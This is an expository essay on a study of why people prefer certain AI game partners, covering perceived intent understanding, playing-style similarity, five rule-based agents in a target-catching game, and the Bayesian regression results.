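# Perceived understanding of intent and similarity of playing style in the choice of an AI partner

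## Two judgements about an AI partner and the choice they may explain

When a person and an AI work on the same task and each takes its own actions, the person soon forms opinions of the AI as a partner. Two of these opinions interest researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction. One is that the AI understands what the person is trying to do, and the other is that it plays or works the way the person does. People who hold either opinion are more likely to want to work with the AI again, but it is harder to establish whether the opinion is the reason.

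Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people play a computer game in which they caught moving targets for points alongside an AI that steered its own square around the same field. When both go for the same target, one version of the AI carries on and may get there first, because it receives no information about where the player has clicked. Another version removes the clicked target from its list and goes for a different one. One player wrote of an AI partner that "it would get out of the way and let me grab the target", and compared it to a teammate. That player could see only the AI's square changing direction and a coloured cross-hair on the target it was pursuing, not its planning.

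### The terms

An AI partner is an AI that takes its own actions towards a goal it shares with a person. A chatbot that drafts an email on request is not one, and neither is a system that recommends a diagnosis and leaves the decision to a doctor. The distinction matters because a person can ignore advice that misreads what they want, whereas a partner that misreads it has already acted on the mistake.

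Perceived intent understanding is a person's judgement that the AI knows what they are trying to do, whether or not it does. Perceived style similarity is the judgement that the AI plays or works the way the person does. Mayer and colleagues measured both by asking players to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with "The bot understood my intentions" and "The bot had a similar playing style to me".

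Both judgements can be wrong. For example, an AI that stays on the far side of the field for reasons unrelated to the player will never take the player's target, and the player may well think it understands their intent. Perceived similarity of style can be compared with actual similarity, which is how alike the person's and the AI's behaviour or traits are when measured, whatever the person believes.

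Someone who gives the AI six out of seven for understanding may hold no view about whether it has a mind. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) cites a distinction that the communication researchers Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon drew in 2000. People apply social rules to computers without thinking about it, which differs from deliberately believing that the machine has human characteristics.

### Ways of measuring willingness

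Willingness to work with the AI means that a person chooses it over another partner, says they prefer it, or keeps working with it when they could stop. A result for one of these acts may not hold for the others.

Mayer and colleagues used the simplest measure, a forced choice, in which the player must pick one of two partners. It gives a clear ranking, but a player who disliked both still has to pick one.

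A stated preference can give more detail. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), people collected coins in a small room with AI co-players. After every two rounds, they rated on a five-point scale which of the two co-players they preferred. One player can gain at the other's expense in this game, so the co-players are AI partners only in a loose sense. People lose nothing by giving such answers, and they may say what they think the researchers want to hear. McKee and colleagues therefore ran a further study, with points worth money, in which 301 people each played one round with a single AI and then decided whether to play the next round with it or alone. The researchers treat this decision as a stand-in for the decision whether to adopt an AI system at all.

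The alternative on offer matters here. An AI could win every forced choice against other AIs and still lose to playing alone.

The remaining measure is continued use, meaning whether people keep working with the AI over days or weeks. This is the measure closest to what a developer would care about, and a preference after a few minutes of play may predict it poorly. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, distinguish how closely a person and an AI work together within one task from how far their cooperation extends across many tasks. They expect the sense of being a team to develop mainly as good episodes accumulate.

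### Why being understood might matter

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants and intends. People use it constantly with one another, so they need to say much less. An AI that can infer these things by any means, even from a mouse click, can stay out of a person's way without being told.

Joint activity theory explains why this should help. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, took Herbert Clark's account of how people hold a conversation and extended it to relay races, road traffic and automated systems. For them an activity is joint when the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. Two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms are not performing a duet. Coordination then has three requirements:

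- **Interpredictability.** Each party can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them, and takes care to be foreseeable in turn.
- **Common ground.** The parties share the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that bear on the task, and they keep this stock up to date and repair it when it fails. It is what lets a relay runner say one word and have the next runner put out a hand for the baton.
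- **Directability.** Each party can change what the other is doing as conditions change.

These requirements rest on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to put up with some inconvenience in order to work together. In their example of a convoy, Bob wants to follow Alice home from a party because he does not know the way. If Alice has agreed to lead him, she drives more slowly than she would like and avoids the complicated shortcut. If Bob is unsure whether she agreed, a few turns down side streets may convince him that she is lost, and he stops following her.

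The yielding AI in the target game fits this scheme fairly well. The player's click acts as a signal, and the AI changes course in response. It also gives up a target it might have caught, much as Alice gives up her shortcut. Although the AI has not agreed to anything, to the player it looks like a partner keeping an agreement.

Clark's work also suggests how a player infers from the AI's movement what it understands. Klein and colleagues describe his ladder of joint action, in which the receiver of a message has to notice it, take in its content, understand it and act on it. Success at a higher step is evidence of success at the lower ones, so someone who replies sensibly to an email has evidently read it. Similarly, an AI that turns away from the clicked target seems to have noticed the click and understood what it meant. This inference is usually sound between people but less reliable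 with an AI, because a program can act appropriately with very little understanding.

The inference may matter a good deal for coordination even if it is wrong. In the chapter *Common ground*, Clark wrote that joint action draws on people's information about the world, but only on "that part we think they share with us". A player who thinks the AI knows which target they have chosen will commit to it and plan the next one, while one who doubts this may rush or switch targets, even when the AI was going to give way.

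A rival view holds that the understanding that matters is the user's understanding of the AI. "I understand the AI" and "the AI understands me" are separate judgements, and Mayer and colleagues asked about them in separate questions. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) said that automated agents must be designed from the start so that users can see what the agent is doing and will do next, and can redirect it. Neither requires the agent to understand its user. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) goes further. Drawing on a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, it argues that people benefited from understanding the agent better, and that pretending an AI has a theory of mind might hinder collaboration.

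The two directions are hard to separate fully, though. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024), which works through imagined future products, describes a mutual theory of mind, in which a person and an AI each model the other and update that model as they interact. It counts the person's understanding of what the AI knows about them as one part of this. Perceived intent understanding belongs to that part, because it is a person's belief about what the AI knows about them.

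### Why playing alike might matter

One practical reason to prefer an AI partner that plays as the person does is that it should be easier to predict. Klein and colleagues note that people often predict others by assuming they will see events and react to them as they themselves would. This shortcut is weaker than taking the other's point of view, but it takes little effort and works best when the other party is in fact similar. It should therefore help a person predict a similar AI even if they have never thought about how it works.

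The other part is social. The similarity-attraction hypothesis holds that people are drawn to those who resemble them in attitudes, values or personality. The psychologist Donn Byrne gave it its classic form in 1971 with a reinforcement model, in which agreement is rewarding and people come to like whoever supplies the reward. A competing account treats similarity as information. If I think well of my own opinions, I have grounds to think well of someone who shares them. Montoya and Horton (2013) compared the two explanations across 240 laboratory studies in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*. The difference matters for an AI partner because, on the information account, a weak player has little reason to like an AI that plays the same way.

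Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, pooled 460 effect sizes from 313 laboratory and field investigations of attraction between people. Attraction correlated at 0.47 with actual similarity and at 0.39 with perceived similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Squaring these correlations shows that actual similarity was associated with about 22 per cent of the variation in attraction, and perceived similarity with about 15 per cent.

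Actual similarity had the larger average effect on attraction, but its effect varied by type of study. It was strongest when participants had not interacted with the other person, weaker after a brief interaction, and not significant in existing relationships. Perceived similarity predicted attraction in all three settings. A review of research on long-term couples, covered in PsyPost's *Similarity in long-term romantic couples probably matters less than we think*, likewise found only a modest and inconsistent link between similarity and how well relationships turn out.

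Playing a few rounds of a game with an unfamiliar AI most resembles the short-interaction studies, so on this evidence both kinds of similarity could play a part. In existing relationships, however, people who have been together for years may see themselves as alike because they are fond of each other. Perceived similarity would then predict attraction in those relationships without having caused it.

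It is also uncertain which kinds of similarity that matter between people also matter with machines. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a topic with an AI assistant. Participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions, while a matching personality made little or no difference. These assistants only talked, and opinions and personality are both quite different from playing style.

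The opposing consideration is complementarity, where the partner does what the person does not, so that their efforts add up. Two players who both chase the nearest valuable target will keep colliding, and the problem gets worse the more alike they are. Klein and colleagues state that common ground does not require partners to know or think the same things. Differences in role and training can improve a team's work, although the team may spend more effort clearing up misunderstandings.

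Similarity and complementarity need not conflict, because they can concern different features of play. Another participant quoted by Mayer and colleagues complained that one AI kept changing direction to chase the highest-scoring targets, whereas the participant and the blue bot preferred to stay and cover one part of the field. If the two covered different parts, their shared style kept them out of each other's way. A rating of "similar playing style" does not show which feature of play the person had in mind.

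### Where trust comes in

Trust is a willingness to rely on a partner and accept the risk that it fails. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is what people perceive in the partner. Trustworthiness has three parts: ability (doing the job and working with others), integrity (being credible and consistent) and benevolence (caring about the good of the team). Trust has a cognitive side, based on an assessment of reliability and competence, and an affective side, based on emotion and closeness.

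Perceived intent understanding could affect more than one aspect of trustworthiness. A player may think the yielding AI is good at reading clicks, which is a matter of ability, or that it puts the player's wishes first, which is closer to benevolence. Georganta and Ulfert treat perceived similarity as a separate influence on trust, alongside trustworthiness.

A player can also trust one AI partner more but be more willing to play with another. For example, a player might leave the hardest targets to a fast, reliable AI, then pick a slower one for the next round because it is more fun to play with.

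### Three readings of a correlation

If players who rate an AI as more understanding also choose it more often, researchers may report the strength of that finding with a Bayes factor or Cohen's d. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are under the hypothesis of an effect than under the hypothesis of no effect, so a value of 1 favours neither. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual scores. A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. With enough participants, a small effect can produce a large Bayes factor, and researchers cannot tell from either number why the ratings and choices are related.

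The judgement may cause the preference. The player concludes that the AI understands their intent, finds this pleasant or useful, and picks the AI for that reason. Most of the theory above predicts this.

Players' general liking for a partner may instead raise every specific rating they give it, including those for understanding and similarity. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Asking for the ratings before the choice does not remove the problem, because the liking has already formed during play. Some evidence suggests that a halo is not the full explanation. In the two stated-preference studies by McKee and colleagues, players favoured the AI they had rated as warmer, but with warmth held constant they leaned towards the one they had rated as less competent. A halo alone should have raised both ratings for the preferred AI. It may still account for a good part of the link with warmth.

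A third factor may instead cause both the rating and the choice. An AI that gives way takes fewer of the player's targets. Mayer and colleagues counted each target taken this way as a "steal", and also recorded score inequality, the absolute difference between the player's score and the AI's. Losing targets is annoying, and being left far behind may be too. A player could choose the yielding AI just to avoid both, and also rate it as understanding their intent because it appears to. The rating would then predict the choice quite well without influencing it.

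If researchers assign the yielding AI at random and people prefer it, the preference cannot have caused the yielding. The yielding AI still differs from the other in both how understanding it seems and how many targets it takes, so the experiment shows that the behaviour matters but not whether the judgement does. To isolate the effect of the judgement, researchers would have to change what players believe without changing how the AI plays, for example by telling only half of them that it can see their clicks.

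## A target-catching game with five AI partners

Mayer and colleagues varied how the AI played and left players to form their own beliefs about it. They built five AI partners on one planning program, so they knew exactly how any two differed. After people had played with two of the five, the team asked which one they preferred. The team posted the work as a preprint in February 2025, revised it that October and published it in a journal in February 2026. The journal version adds a second, smaller experiment, and its main figures for the first experiment match those in the original preprint.

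### How a session ran

The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for online studies, and analysed the 287 who gave complete responses. After a tutorial and a check that they understood the game, participants played four rounds of three minutes each. Each person played two rounds with each of two of the five agents, one at a target density of 5 and one at a density of 15. The researchers balanced the order of agents and densities across participants.

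After each pair of rounds, players rated both bots on eight statements, with the two rating grids side by side on the screen. Two statements were that the bot understood the player's intentions and that it had a similar playing style. The other six were that the bot and the player were a team, that the bot was competent, that the player understood the bot's intentions, that the player had contributed more, that the bot was easy to play with, and that it was fun to play with. Players then picked the bot they preferred and wrote a few words about why.

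In the second pair of rounds, the same two agents returned in different colours. A player who had started with a green bot and a purple bot now met a copper one and a blue one. The researchers wanted players to judge the second pair afresh, so they did not tell them that these were the same programs. The new target density also made this harder to notice. As far as players knew, they had spent three minutes with each partner before choosing between them.

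A target is worth between zero and fifteen points, and low-value targets are more common than high-value ones. The player clicks on a target and the game steers the player's square along the best route to it, so playing well depends on choosing the right targets. The square also collects any target it passes over on the way. Some clicks fail because the target leaves the field before the square can reach it.

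When the player or the AI catches a target, it disappears from view, but the game keeps computing its path and doesn't add a replacement until the invisible target would have reached the edge of the field. Catching targets quickly therefore doesn't bring new ones any sooner. At a density of 5, there are often fewer than five targets to chase, and each one the AI catches leaves one fewer for the player.

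### One planner, five rules

All five agents use the same planner. It lists every possible sequence of up to three catches, works out where the agent's square and the targets will be after each catch, and picks the sequence worth the most points. With five targets in view there are 85 sequences, and with fifteen there are 2,955. The researchers limited sequences to three catches because the program had to replan in real time.

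The planner gives later catches less value because better targets may appear in the meantime. It multiplies the value of a future catch by 0.9 for each new target expected to appear before then, so a ten-point target counts for 8.1 points if two new targets are expected first.

The agents change course only when a new plan is worth at least 20 per cent more than the current one. If they always followed the best plan available, they would swerve whenever a target entered the field. Mayer and colleagues chose the 20 per cent threshold through pilot studies, in which people found the AI erratic at lower settings and rigid at higher ones.

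The Ignorant agent, which carries on whatever the player clicks, is this planner and nothing more.

The Omit agent yields to the player by removing from its list the target the player clicked and any others the player's square will collect on the way. It updates the list whenever the player clicks somewhere else.

The remaining three agents are versions of Omit with one further rule each:

- Divide splits the field in half, with the dividing line at right angles to the line between the player and the centre. It considers only targets that it can catch in the half where the player is not. The split turns as the player moves.
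- Delay pauses after each catch before it picks another target. The pause follows a running average of the player's own last five response times, so it shortens if the player speeds up.
- Bottom-Feeder turns the point values upside down and goes for the cheapest target available.

Suppose the player is on the left of the field and has just clicked target A, worth 12 points. Target B, worth 3, lies on the player's route to A. Target C, worth 9, is also on the left but off that route. Targets D and E, worth 7 and 1, are on the right. Suppose also that the AI can reach all five equally quickly, and consider only its next catch.

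| Agent | Targets it considers | Its next move |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | A, B, C, D, E | Heads for A, and may get there before the player |
| Omit | C, D, E | Heads for C |
| Divide | D, E | Heads for D |
| Delay | C, D, E | Waits about as long as the player usually does, then heads for C |
| Bottom-Feeder | C, D, E | Heads for E |

Suppose a new target worth 10 points appears while Omit is on its way to C. The gain over C is about 11 per cent, so Omit keeps heading for C. It would have switched to a target worth 12 points.

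If the player instead drops A and clicks C, Omit has to give up C at once and can target A again. Delay may still be waiting, in which case it never sets off for C and the player never sees it give way. Its delay can keep the player from noticing that it has access to their intention. The Ignorant agent continues towards A, which now suits the player, so it can look considerate by luck even though it has no such access.

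### Scores and stolen targets

The researchers expressed each score as a share of the points available in the round. The Ignorant agent scored more than the other agents at both target densities, and people scored least when they played with it.

When targets were scarce, people scored higher with the other agents than with Ignorant (Bayes factor above 100). They scored highest with Delay, followed by Divide. When targets were plentiful, they scored highest with Bottom-Feeder, which leaves the valuable targets alone, though the agent affected their scores less. Higher scores don't necessarily mean that people played better, because the supply of targets is fixed and a slow or undemanding partner leaves more for them to catch.

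The players' stated goal was the highest possible team score. With scarce targets, teams with the Ignorant agent scored highest and teams with Omit came close behind. With plentiful targets, the Omit teams were slightly ahead, but the Bayes factor for that difference was between 0.4 and 1. Mayer and colleagues count a Bayes factor as evidence of no difference only if it is below a third, so this result is inconclusive. They write that considerate design can make an AI more likeable without reducing performance. That may well be true of Omit, but the experiment failed to find a loss rather than showing that there was none.

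The Ignorant agent also stole the most targets from players, as expected from its design. A player whose target is stolen loses both its points and the time spent travelling towards it. The other four agents never plan to take a target that the player has clicked, although their squares may still run over one on the way elsewhere.

### What players thought of the agents

The Ignorant agent's average ratings differed from those of the other four on every statement except "I understood the bot's intentions", on which all five agents scored about the same. This pattern did not always hold for competence. Players rated Ignorant, Divide and Delay equally when targets were scarce, and they rated Bottom-Feeder below all the others, including Ignorant, when targets were plentiful. Bottom-Feeder's low rating is reasonable, since it chases one-point targets even when more valuable ones are available.

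Ratings of "I understood the bot's intentions" did not differ between the agents, yet players still avoided Ignorant. If their choice depended on understanding the AI, one would expect the least popular agent to be the hardest to understand. The ratings may be similar because the shared planner's 20 per cent rule keeps all five agents from darting about, and the coloured cross-hair shows what each one is pursuing.

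The ratings of Bottom-Feeder suggest that players distinguished between an agent that understood them and one that played like them. When targets were plentiful, players rated Bottom-Feeder and Ignorant about equally low for similarity of style, and the other three agents higher. But they rated Ignorant lower than all four other agents, including Bottom-Feeder, for understanding their intentions. So an agent can seem to understand what a player wants even if its style seems different from theirs. A halo effect alone would have made the two ratings rise and fall together.

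It is less obvious why players rated Ignorant as unlike themselves but Omit as more like them, since the two agents plan in the same way and value targets identically. Perhaps most people avoid a target once they see the AI's cross-hair on it, in which case Omit, which also gives way, really does play more like them. Or players may have disliked Ignorant and so rated it lower on similarity as well as on the other measures. Comparing players' choices of target with each agent's would help to decide between these explanations, but Mayer and colleagues report only perceived similarity.

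### Omit against Ignorant

Of the ten possible pairs, Omit and Ignorant provide the clearest test of whether access to the player's intention matters. The two agents use the same planner, move at the same speed and value targets in the same way, but only Omit receives the click and has a rule for using it.

Mayer and colleagues report that players chose Omit over Ignorant 82 per cent of the time when targets were scarce and 71 per cent of the time when they were plentiful. If the researchers split the 287 participants evenly among the ten pairs of partners, only about 29 people chose between these two. The 95 per cent intervals would then be roughly 65 to 92 per cent for scarce targets and 53 to 84 per cent for plentiful ones, so the second barely excludes an even split. The same people made both choices, so the two results are not independent.

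The other pairings considerably strengthen the finding. At both target densities, players preferred each of the four other agents to Ignorant, with 71 to 86 per cent choosing the rival. Overall, they picked Ignorant in 20 per cent of its pairings when targets were scarce and 23 per cent when they were plentiful. All four rivals receive the click, but three also have an extra rule, so these pairings don't isolate the effect of the click as well. Still, together they involve about 115 people, and the preference for agents that receive the click is unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

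The intention here is very simple, and the player declares it by clicking. Omit uses the click and at most projects the player's route. It does not infer what the player wants from their movements or earlier catches. The experiment therefore tests whether people prefer an AI that respects a declared intention. An AI that guesses an undeclared one will sometimes be wrong, and players may react badly to that.

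A more serious difficulty is that researchers cannot tell from this contrast whether players liked being understood or liked being left alone. Omit uses the click only to avoid the player's targets, and an AI could hardly use it any other way in this game, because either party can only catch a target or leave it.

The other agents do not resolve this, because Divide, Delay and Bottom-Feeder also have access to the player's click, as Omit does. None of the five leaves the player alone without information about which target the player wants. Such an agent would be easy to build. It might stay in the far half of the field and receive no clicks, or it might skip as many targets as Omit does but choose which ones to skip at random. If players liked that agent as much as Omit, being left alone would be enough to explain the preference. If they still preferred Omit, it would matter that the AI left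 the right targets to the player.

Some of the existing pairings offer a little evidence on this question. Divide gives the player more room than Omit, so people who mainly want to be left alone should favour it. With plentiful targets, 71 per cent chose Divide over Omit, but with scarce targets, when the two parties are most likely to get in each other's way, 57 per cent chose Omit. Only about 29 people compared the pair, so 57 per cent is close to chance. Still, there is no sign that players wanted as much distance as possible.

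Comparing Omit with Delay roughly tests whether players prefer a partner similar to themselves. Delay is the only agent that copies something from the player, the pace of their actions, but players chose Omit over Delay 77 per cent of the time when targets were scarce and 65 per cent when they were plentiful. This suggests that matching a person's reaction time is not enough to make an AI a more attractive partner. I would not draw broader conclusions about similarity, because pace is a small part of playing style and a partner that pauses after every catch may look sluggish.

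### A second experiment with a bonus

In the first experiment everyone received the same five dollars, so players had no financial reason to care about the team's score. Mayer and colleagues therefore ran the game again with 93 new participants and offered a two-dollar bonus to those whose team total over the four rounds was in the top half for their condition. They also had each person choose a partner before the ratings in one pair of rounds and after them in the other, in case the questionnaire had influenced the choice. The order made no meaningful difference to which ratings were associated with the choice.

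Players now chose Omit in 74 per cent of its pairings, compared with 64 per cent in the first experiment, and the Bayes factor for the change was above 100. Divide fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Ignorant rose from 22 to 31 per cent, but there was no good evidence of a real change, and players still chose it least. The researchers suggest that the bonus nudged people towards a partner that was both productive and considerate.

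I find this only partly convincing. The participants in the second experiment were different people and on average about eight years older, so something other than the bonus might have affected their choices. More importantly, the bonus depended on the rounds, and nobody could earn more by choosing the stronger partner. Whichever agent a player picked, the next pair of rounds used the same two agents, and no rounds followed the last choice. In McKee and colleagues' study, by contrast, the choice determined whether people played the next round with the AI. The second experiment usefully shows that people playing for a bonus still say they prefer Omit, but it doesn't show what they would give up to play with it.

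### Limits of the experiment

A player can notice within three minutes that an AI keeps taking their targets, but that is probably too little time to learn an agent's habits and plan around them. After an hour's practice, a player might come to treat the Ignorant agent as a fast but predictable partner, or might grow more irritated with it. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

The participants were aged 18 to 84, a wider range than in many laboratory studies, and took part on their own computers. They all lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may differ in how much they mind a partner that puts its own score first.

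The agents follow fixed rules, which makes the contrast between Omit and Ignorant clean. An agent that had learned to play by trial and error would differ from the others in many small ways that nobody had chosen. Mayer and colleagues say they would have liked to include learning agents, but the whole game ran in the participant's browser, which made that too demanding. Their absence is also a weakness, because learned agents may well give way less consistently, and people could respond quite differently to a partner that yields nine times out of ten than to one that always yields.

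The Honda Research Institute, which belongs to the carmaker, funded the research and helped design the study and analyze the data. Four of the seven authors work there, and Mayer and colleagues declare no competing interests. Honda has no obvious interest in Omit beating Ignorant, though a company that funds work on AI collaboration presumably hopes to find that considerate design helps. The researchers have put the data and the game's code online, so anyone can redo the analysis or play with each of the five agents.

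## Which ratings predicted the choice when targets were scarce or plentiful

Mayer and colleagues used the eight ratings to predict which bot each player picked, analyzing each target density separately. Perceived intent understanding and perceived style similarity predicted the choice whether targets were scarce or plentiful. No other rating met the researchers' standard of evidence at both densities, although one came very close.

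### How ratings become odds

The analysis uses the Bradley-Terry model, a common way of handling choices between pairs. Each option has a utility, a number for how attractive it is, and the difference between the two utilities sets the odds of choosing one over the other:

log [P(X) / P(Y)] = U(X) − U(Y)

P(X) is the probability that the player picks bot X, and the logarithm is the natural one. If the utilities are equal, the log-odds are zero and the player is equally likely to pick either bot. Mayer and colleagues built the utilities out of the ratings:

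log [P(X) / P(Y)] = b₀ + b₁(X₁ − Y₁) + b₂(X₂ − Y₂) + … + b₈(X₈ − Y₈)

X₁ and Y₁ are the player's ratings of the two bots on the first statement, and b₁ is the weight of that statement in the choice. b₀ accounts for any tendency to pick whichever bot came first. The equation uses only the differences between the two bots' ratings, so ratings of 6 and 7 have the same effect as ratings of 2 and 3.

Suppose a player would otherwise be equally likely to pick either bot, but rates X one unit higher for similarity of style. When targets are scarce, similarity has a weight of 1.26, so the log-odds of picking X rise from 0 to 1.26. This gives odds of about 3.5 to 1 (e^1.26), or a probability of 78 per cent. If the player also rates X one unit lower for understanding their intentions, which has a weight of 0.50, the log-odds fall to 0.76 and the probability to 68 per cent. A one-unit lead in similarity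 changes the probability less when the player already strongly favours one bot. For example, it would raise an 80 per cent chance of picking X to 93 per cent, a gain of 13 points instead of 28.

### The weights

These are the weights for all eight ratings, with 95 per cent credible intervals. Each interval contains the true weight with 95 per cent probability, given the data and the model.

| Rating | Weight, scarce targets | Bayes factor | Weight, plentiful targets | Bayes factor |
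|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar playing style | 1.26 (0.64 to 1.90) | 5,292 | 0.69 (0.00 to 1.26) | 28 |
| The bot understood my intentions | 0.50 (0.00 to 1.16) | 5.0 | 0.82 (0.00 to 1.47) | 42 |
| I understood the bot's intentions | 0.39 (−0.12 to 1.08) | 2.9 | 0.42 (−0.11 to 1.09) | 5.2 |
| We were a team | 1.34 (0.68 to 2.01) | 7,407 | −0.03 (−0.71 to 0.46) | 1.4 |
| Fun to play with | 0.12 (−0.34 to 0.92) | 1.1 | 1.72 (0.79 to 2.58) | about 240,000 |
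| Easy to play with | 0.01 (−0.44 to 0.56) | 0.9 | 1.01 (0.33 to 1.75) | 291 |
| Competent | −0.17 (−0.77 to 0.17) | 1.4 | 0.07 (−0.44 to 0.63) | 1.5 |
| I contributed more | −0.31 (−0.86 to 0.02) | 2.7 | 0.09 (−0.31 to 0.62) | 1.6 |

The Bayes factors here are inclusion Bayes factors. *Inter-trial effects in visual pop-out search*, a study of attention that used the same statistics program, explains that they compare models that contain a predictor with models that leave it out. Eight ratings give 256 possible models. Van den Bergh, Clyde and colleagues (2021), in *A tutorial on Bayesian multi-model linear regression with BAS and JASP*, warn that using the weights from a single best model makes the estimates overconfident. They recommend averaging over all the models, with more probable models counting for more. A rating has a weight of zero in every model that leaves it out, which is probably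 why some of the intervals above stop at exactly zero.

Mayer and colleagues count a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong evidence. The Bayes factor of 5 for intent understanding with scarce targets is therefore moderate evidence, and it is the weakest of the four relevant results. If the models with and without this rating are equally likely beforehand, a Bayes factor of 5 leaves about a one in six chance that the rating doesn't belong in the model. With plentiful targets, that chance is about one in 43.

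With scarce targets, the statement "I understood the bot's intentions" has a Bayes factor of 2.95, just below the threshold of 3. Its weights are almost the same at both densities. These results therefore don't show that players cared only about being understood by the AI and not about understanding it. The evidence for being understood is stronger, but only slightly when targets were scarce. The five agents had about equal average ratings on this statement, so its weight must come mostly from players who met the same agents but disagreed about which one they could understand.

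It is also unclear what a "unit" is, because Mayer and colleagues do not say whether they standardised the predictors by dividing each gap by its standard deviation before fitting the model. Their results suggest that they did. Their companion model uses measures taken from play, such as points, stolen targets and crossed paths. These have quite different units, yet the well-supported weights have nearly the same uncertainty, with standard deviations between 0.15 and 0.19. With 287 choices, that is roughly what one would expect if every predictor had a standard deviation of 1.

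If they treated the ratings the same way, the weight of 1.26 applies to a gap of one standard deviation, not one point on the seven-point scale. If the gaps in similarity ratings had a standard deviation of two points, for example, a one-point lead would raise an even chance of being chosen to 65 per cent, not 78.

### Whether scarcity changes what counts

Similarity has the larger weight when targets are scarce, and intent understanding has a slightly larger one when they are plentiful. This might suggest that people want a partner like themselves when targets are scarce and one that understands them when targets are plentiful.

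The data don't support this. The credible intervals for each judgement overlap a good deal across the two densities. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a change, but a rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent also gives little evidence of one. The similarity weight drops by 0.58, with a standard deviation of about 0.47, and the weight for intent understanding changes by 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.53. Chance could easily produce differences of this size.

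Team feeling and fun shift more clearly between scarce and plentiful targets. The weight for "the bot and I were a team" falls from 1.34 to about zero, a change of about three standard deviations, and its two intervals don't overlap. Fun rises from 0.12 to 1.72 and ease from 0.01 to 1.01, with intervals that barely overlap. A speculative explanation is that players need a teammate who shares targets fairly when there are few, and can consider whether the game is enjoyable once there are many.

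That explanation may be right, but players may also have been reacting to much the same thing at both densities. A player who enjoys playing with a bot will tend to rate it as fun, easy and a good teammate. When ratings are correlated like this, a regression has little information for dividing the weight between them, and small differences in the data can shift it from one to another.

A rating's weight in the choice is also different from its average. Scarcity could change how similar each agent seems without changing how much similarity matters to the choice. Mayer and colleagues found strong evidence (a Bayes factor above 100) that the differences between agents on the similarity rating depended on target density. The same was true of competence and of "I contributed more to the team's performance". They report no such dependence for perceived intent understanding.

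The choices changed too, mostly for two of the agents. Players chose Divide, which keeps to the other half of the field, in 49 per cent of its pairings when targets were scarce and 68 per cent when they were plentiful. Bottom-Feeder, which chases the lowest-value targets, fell from 67 per cent to 44. Omit, Delay and Ignorant each moved by four points or less. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people favour simpler agents when resources are scarce and more complex ones when they are abundant, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from changes in two agents. Players may have chosen Divide more often simply because it had more to do. When the field has five targets, Divide's half often holds none worth catching, whereas fifteen targets keep it busy.

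### The partner that wants what nobody else wants

Bottom-Feeder's results are hard to explain with any simple account of similarity. Its target preferences are the reverse of the player's, yet it was the most popular agent when targets were scarce. Players also rated it as more similar to themselves than Ignorant at that density, although Ignorant values targets exactly as a sensible player would.

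Players may be mistaking complementarity for similarity. A partner that never goes after the player's targets causes no clashes, and a player who notices only that the game is going smoothly may attribute this to a shared style.

The results with plentiful targets count against the idea that avoiding clashes is enough to make a partner seem similar. Bottom-Feeder still left the valuable targets alone, but its similarity rating was now about as low as Ignorant's. Its share of the choices against Omit fell from 56 per cent to 16 per cent. Only about 29 people compared those two agents, but a drop of that size among the same people is hard to attribute to chance.

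Mayer and colleagues offer a better explanation. With at most five targets on the field, one of them already claimed by the player, Bottom-Feeder and Omit have so few targets left that they behave almost identically. If only one remains, it is both the lowest-value and the highest-value target available. So Bottom-Feeder may have seemed similar to the player because its preference for low-value targets hardly showed during the three minutes of play. With fifteen targets on the field, anyone could see it chase a one-point target while a twelve-point target drifted away.

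This doesn't rule out complementarity. Players may have wanted a complementary partner at both densities and found that Bottom-Feeder was one only when targets were scarce. A player who can reach only some of fifteen targets gains little from a partner that ignores the best of the rest. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing which targets each player and each agent went for, and checking whether the similarity ratings follow actual similarity or the number of clashes.

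### Stolen targets and unequal scores

Mayer and colleagues fitted the companion model to five measures taken from play: the player's score, the AI's score, score inequality, AI steals and the number of times their paths crossed.

Score inequality was the only one of the five with support at both densities. Its weight was −0.30 with scarce targets (Bayes factor 7) and −0.47 with plentiful ones (Bayes factor 272), so players tended to avoid the agent whose score was further from their own. Steals mattered more when targets were scarce. Their weight there was −0.75 (Bayes factor above 8,000), which would lower the chance of choosing an agent from 50 to about 32 per cent if it was one unit ahead in steals. When targets were plentiful, players who lost one of the fifteen could easily find another. The weight for steals was then −0.20, and the evidence was inconclusive.

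The researchers' numbers don't support their further conclusion that neither the AI's performance nor the player's own drives preferences. The Bayes factors for the two scores lie between 0.8 and 1.4, which is inconclusive by the researchers' own rule. Score inequality is also calculated from the two scores. When the AI finishes ahead, it is the AI's score minus the player's, so a player who minds scoring badly and one who minds an unequal result are hard to tell apart with this model.

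They add that people dislike falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. That is plausible, but it comes from a plot of average scores for each agent. The regression uses the absolute difference in scores, which treats a fifty-point lead and a fifty-point deficit alike.

To compare the two models, Mayer and colleagues fitted each to 90 per cent of the choices and predicted the remaining 10 per cent, repeating this until they had predicted every choice once. The measures from play predicted 62 per cent of choices correctly at both densities. The ratings predicted 84 per cent with scarce targets and 81 per cent with plentiful ones, too small a difference to be meaningful with 287 choices at each density.

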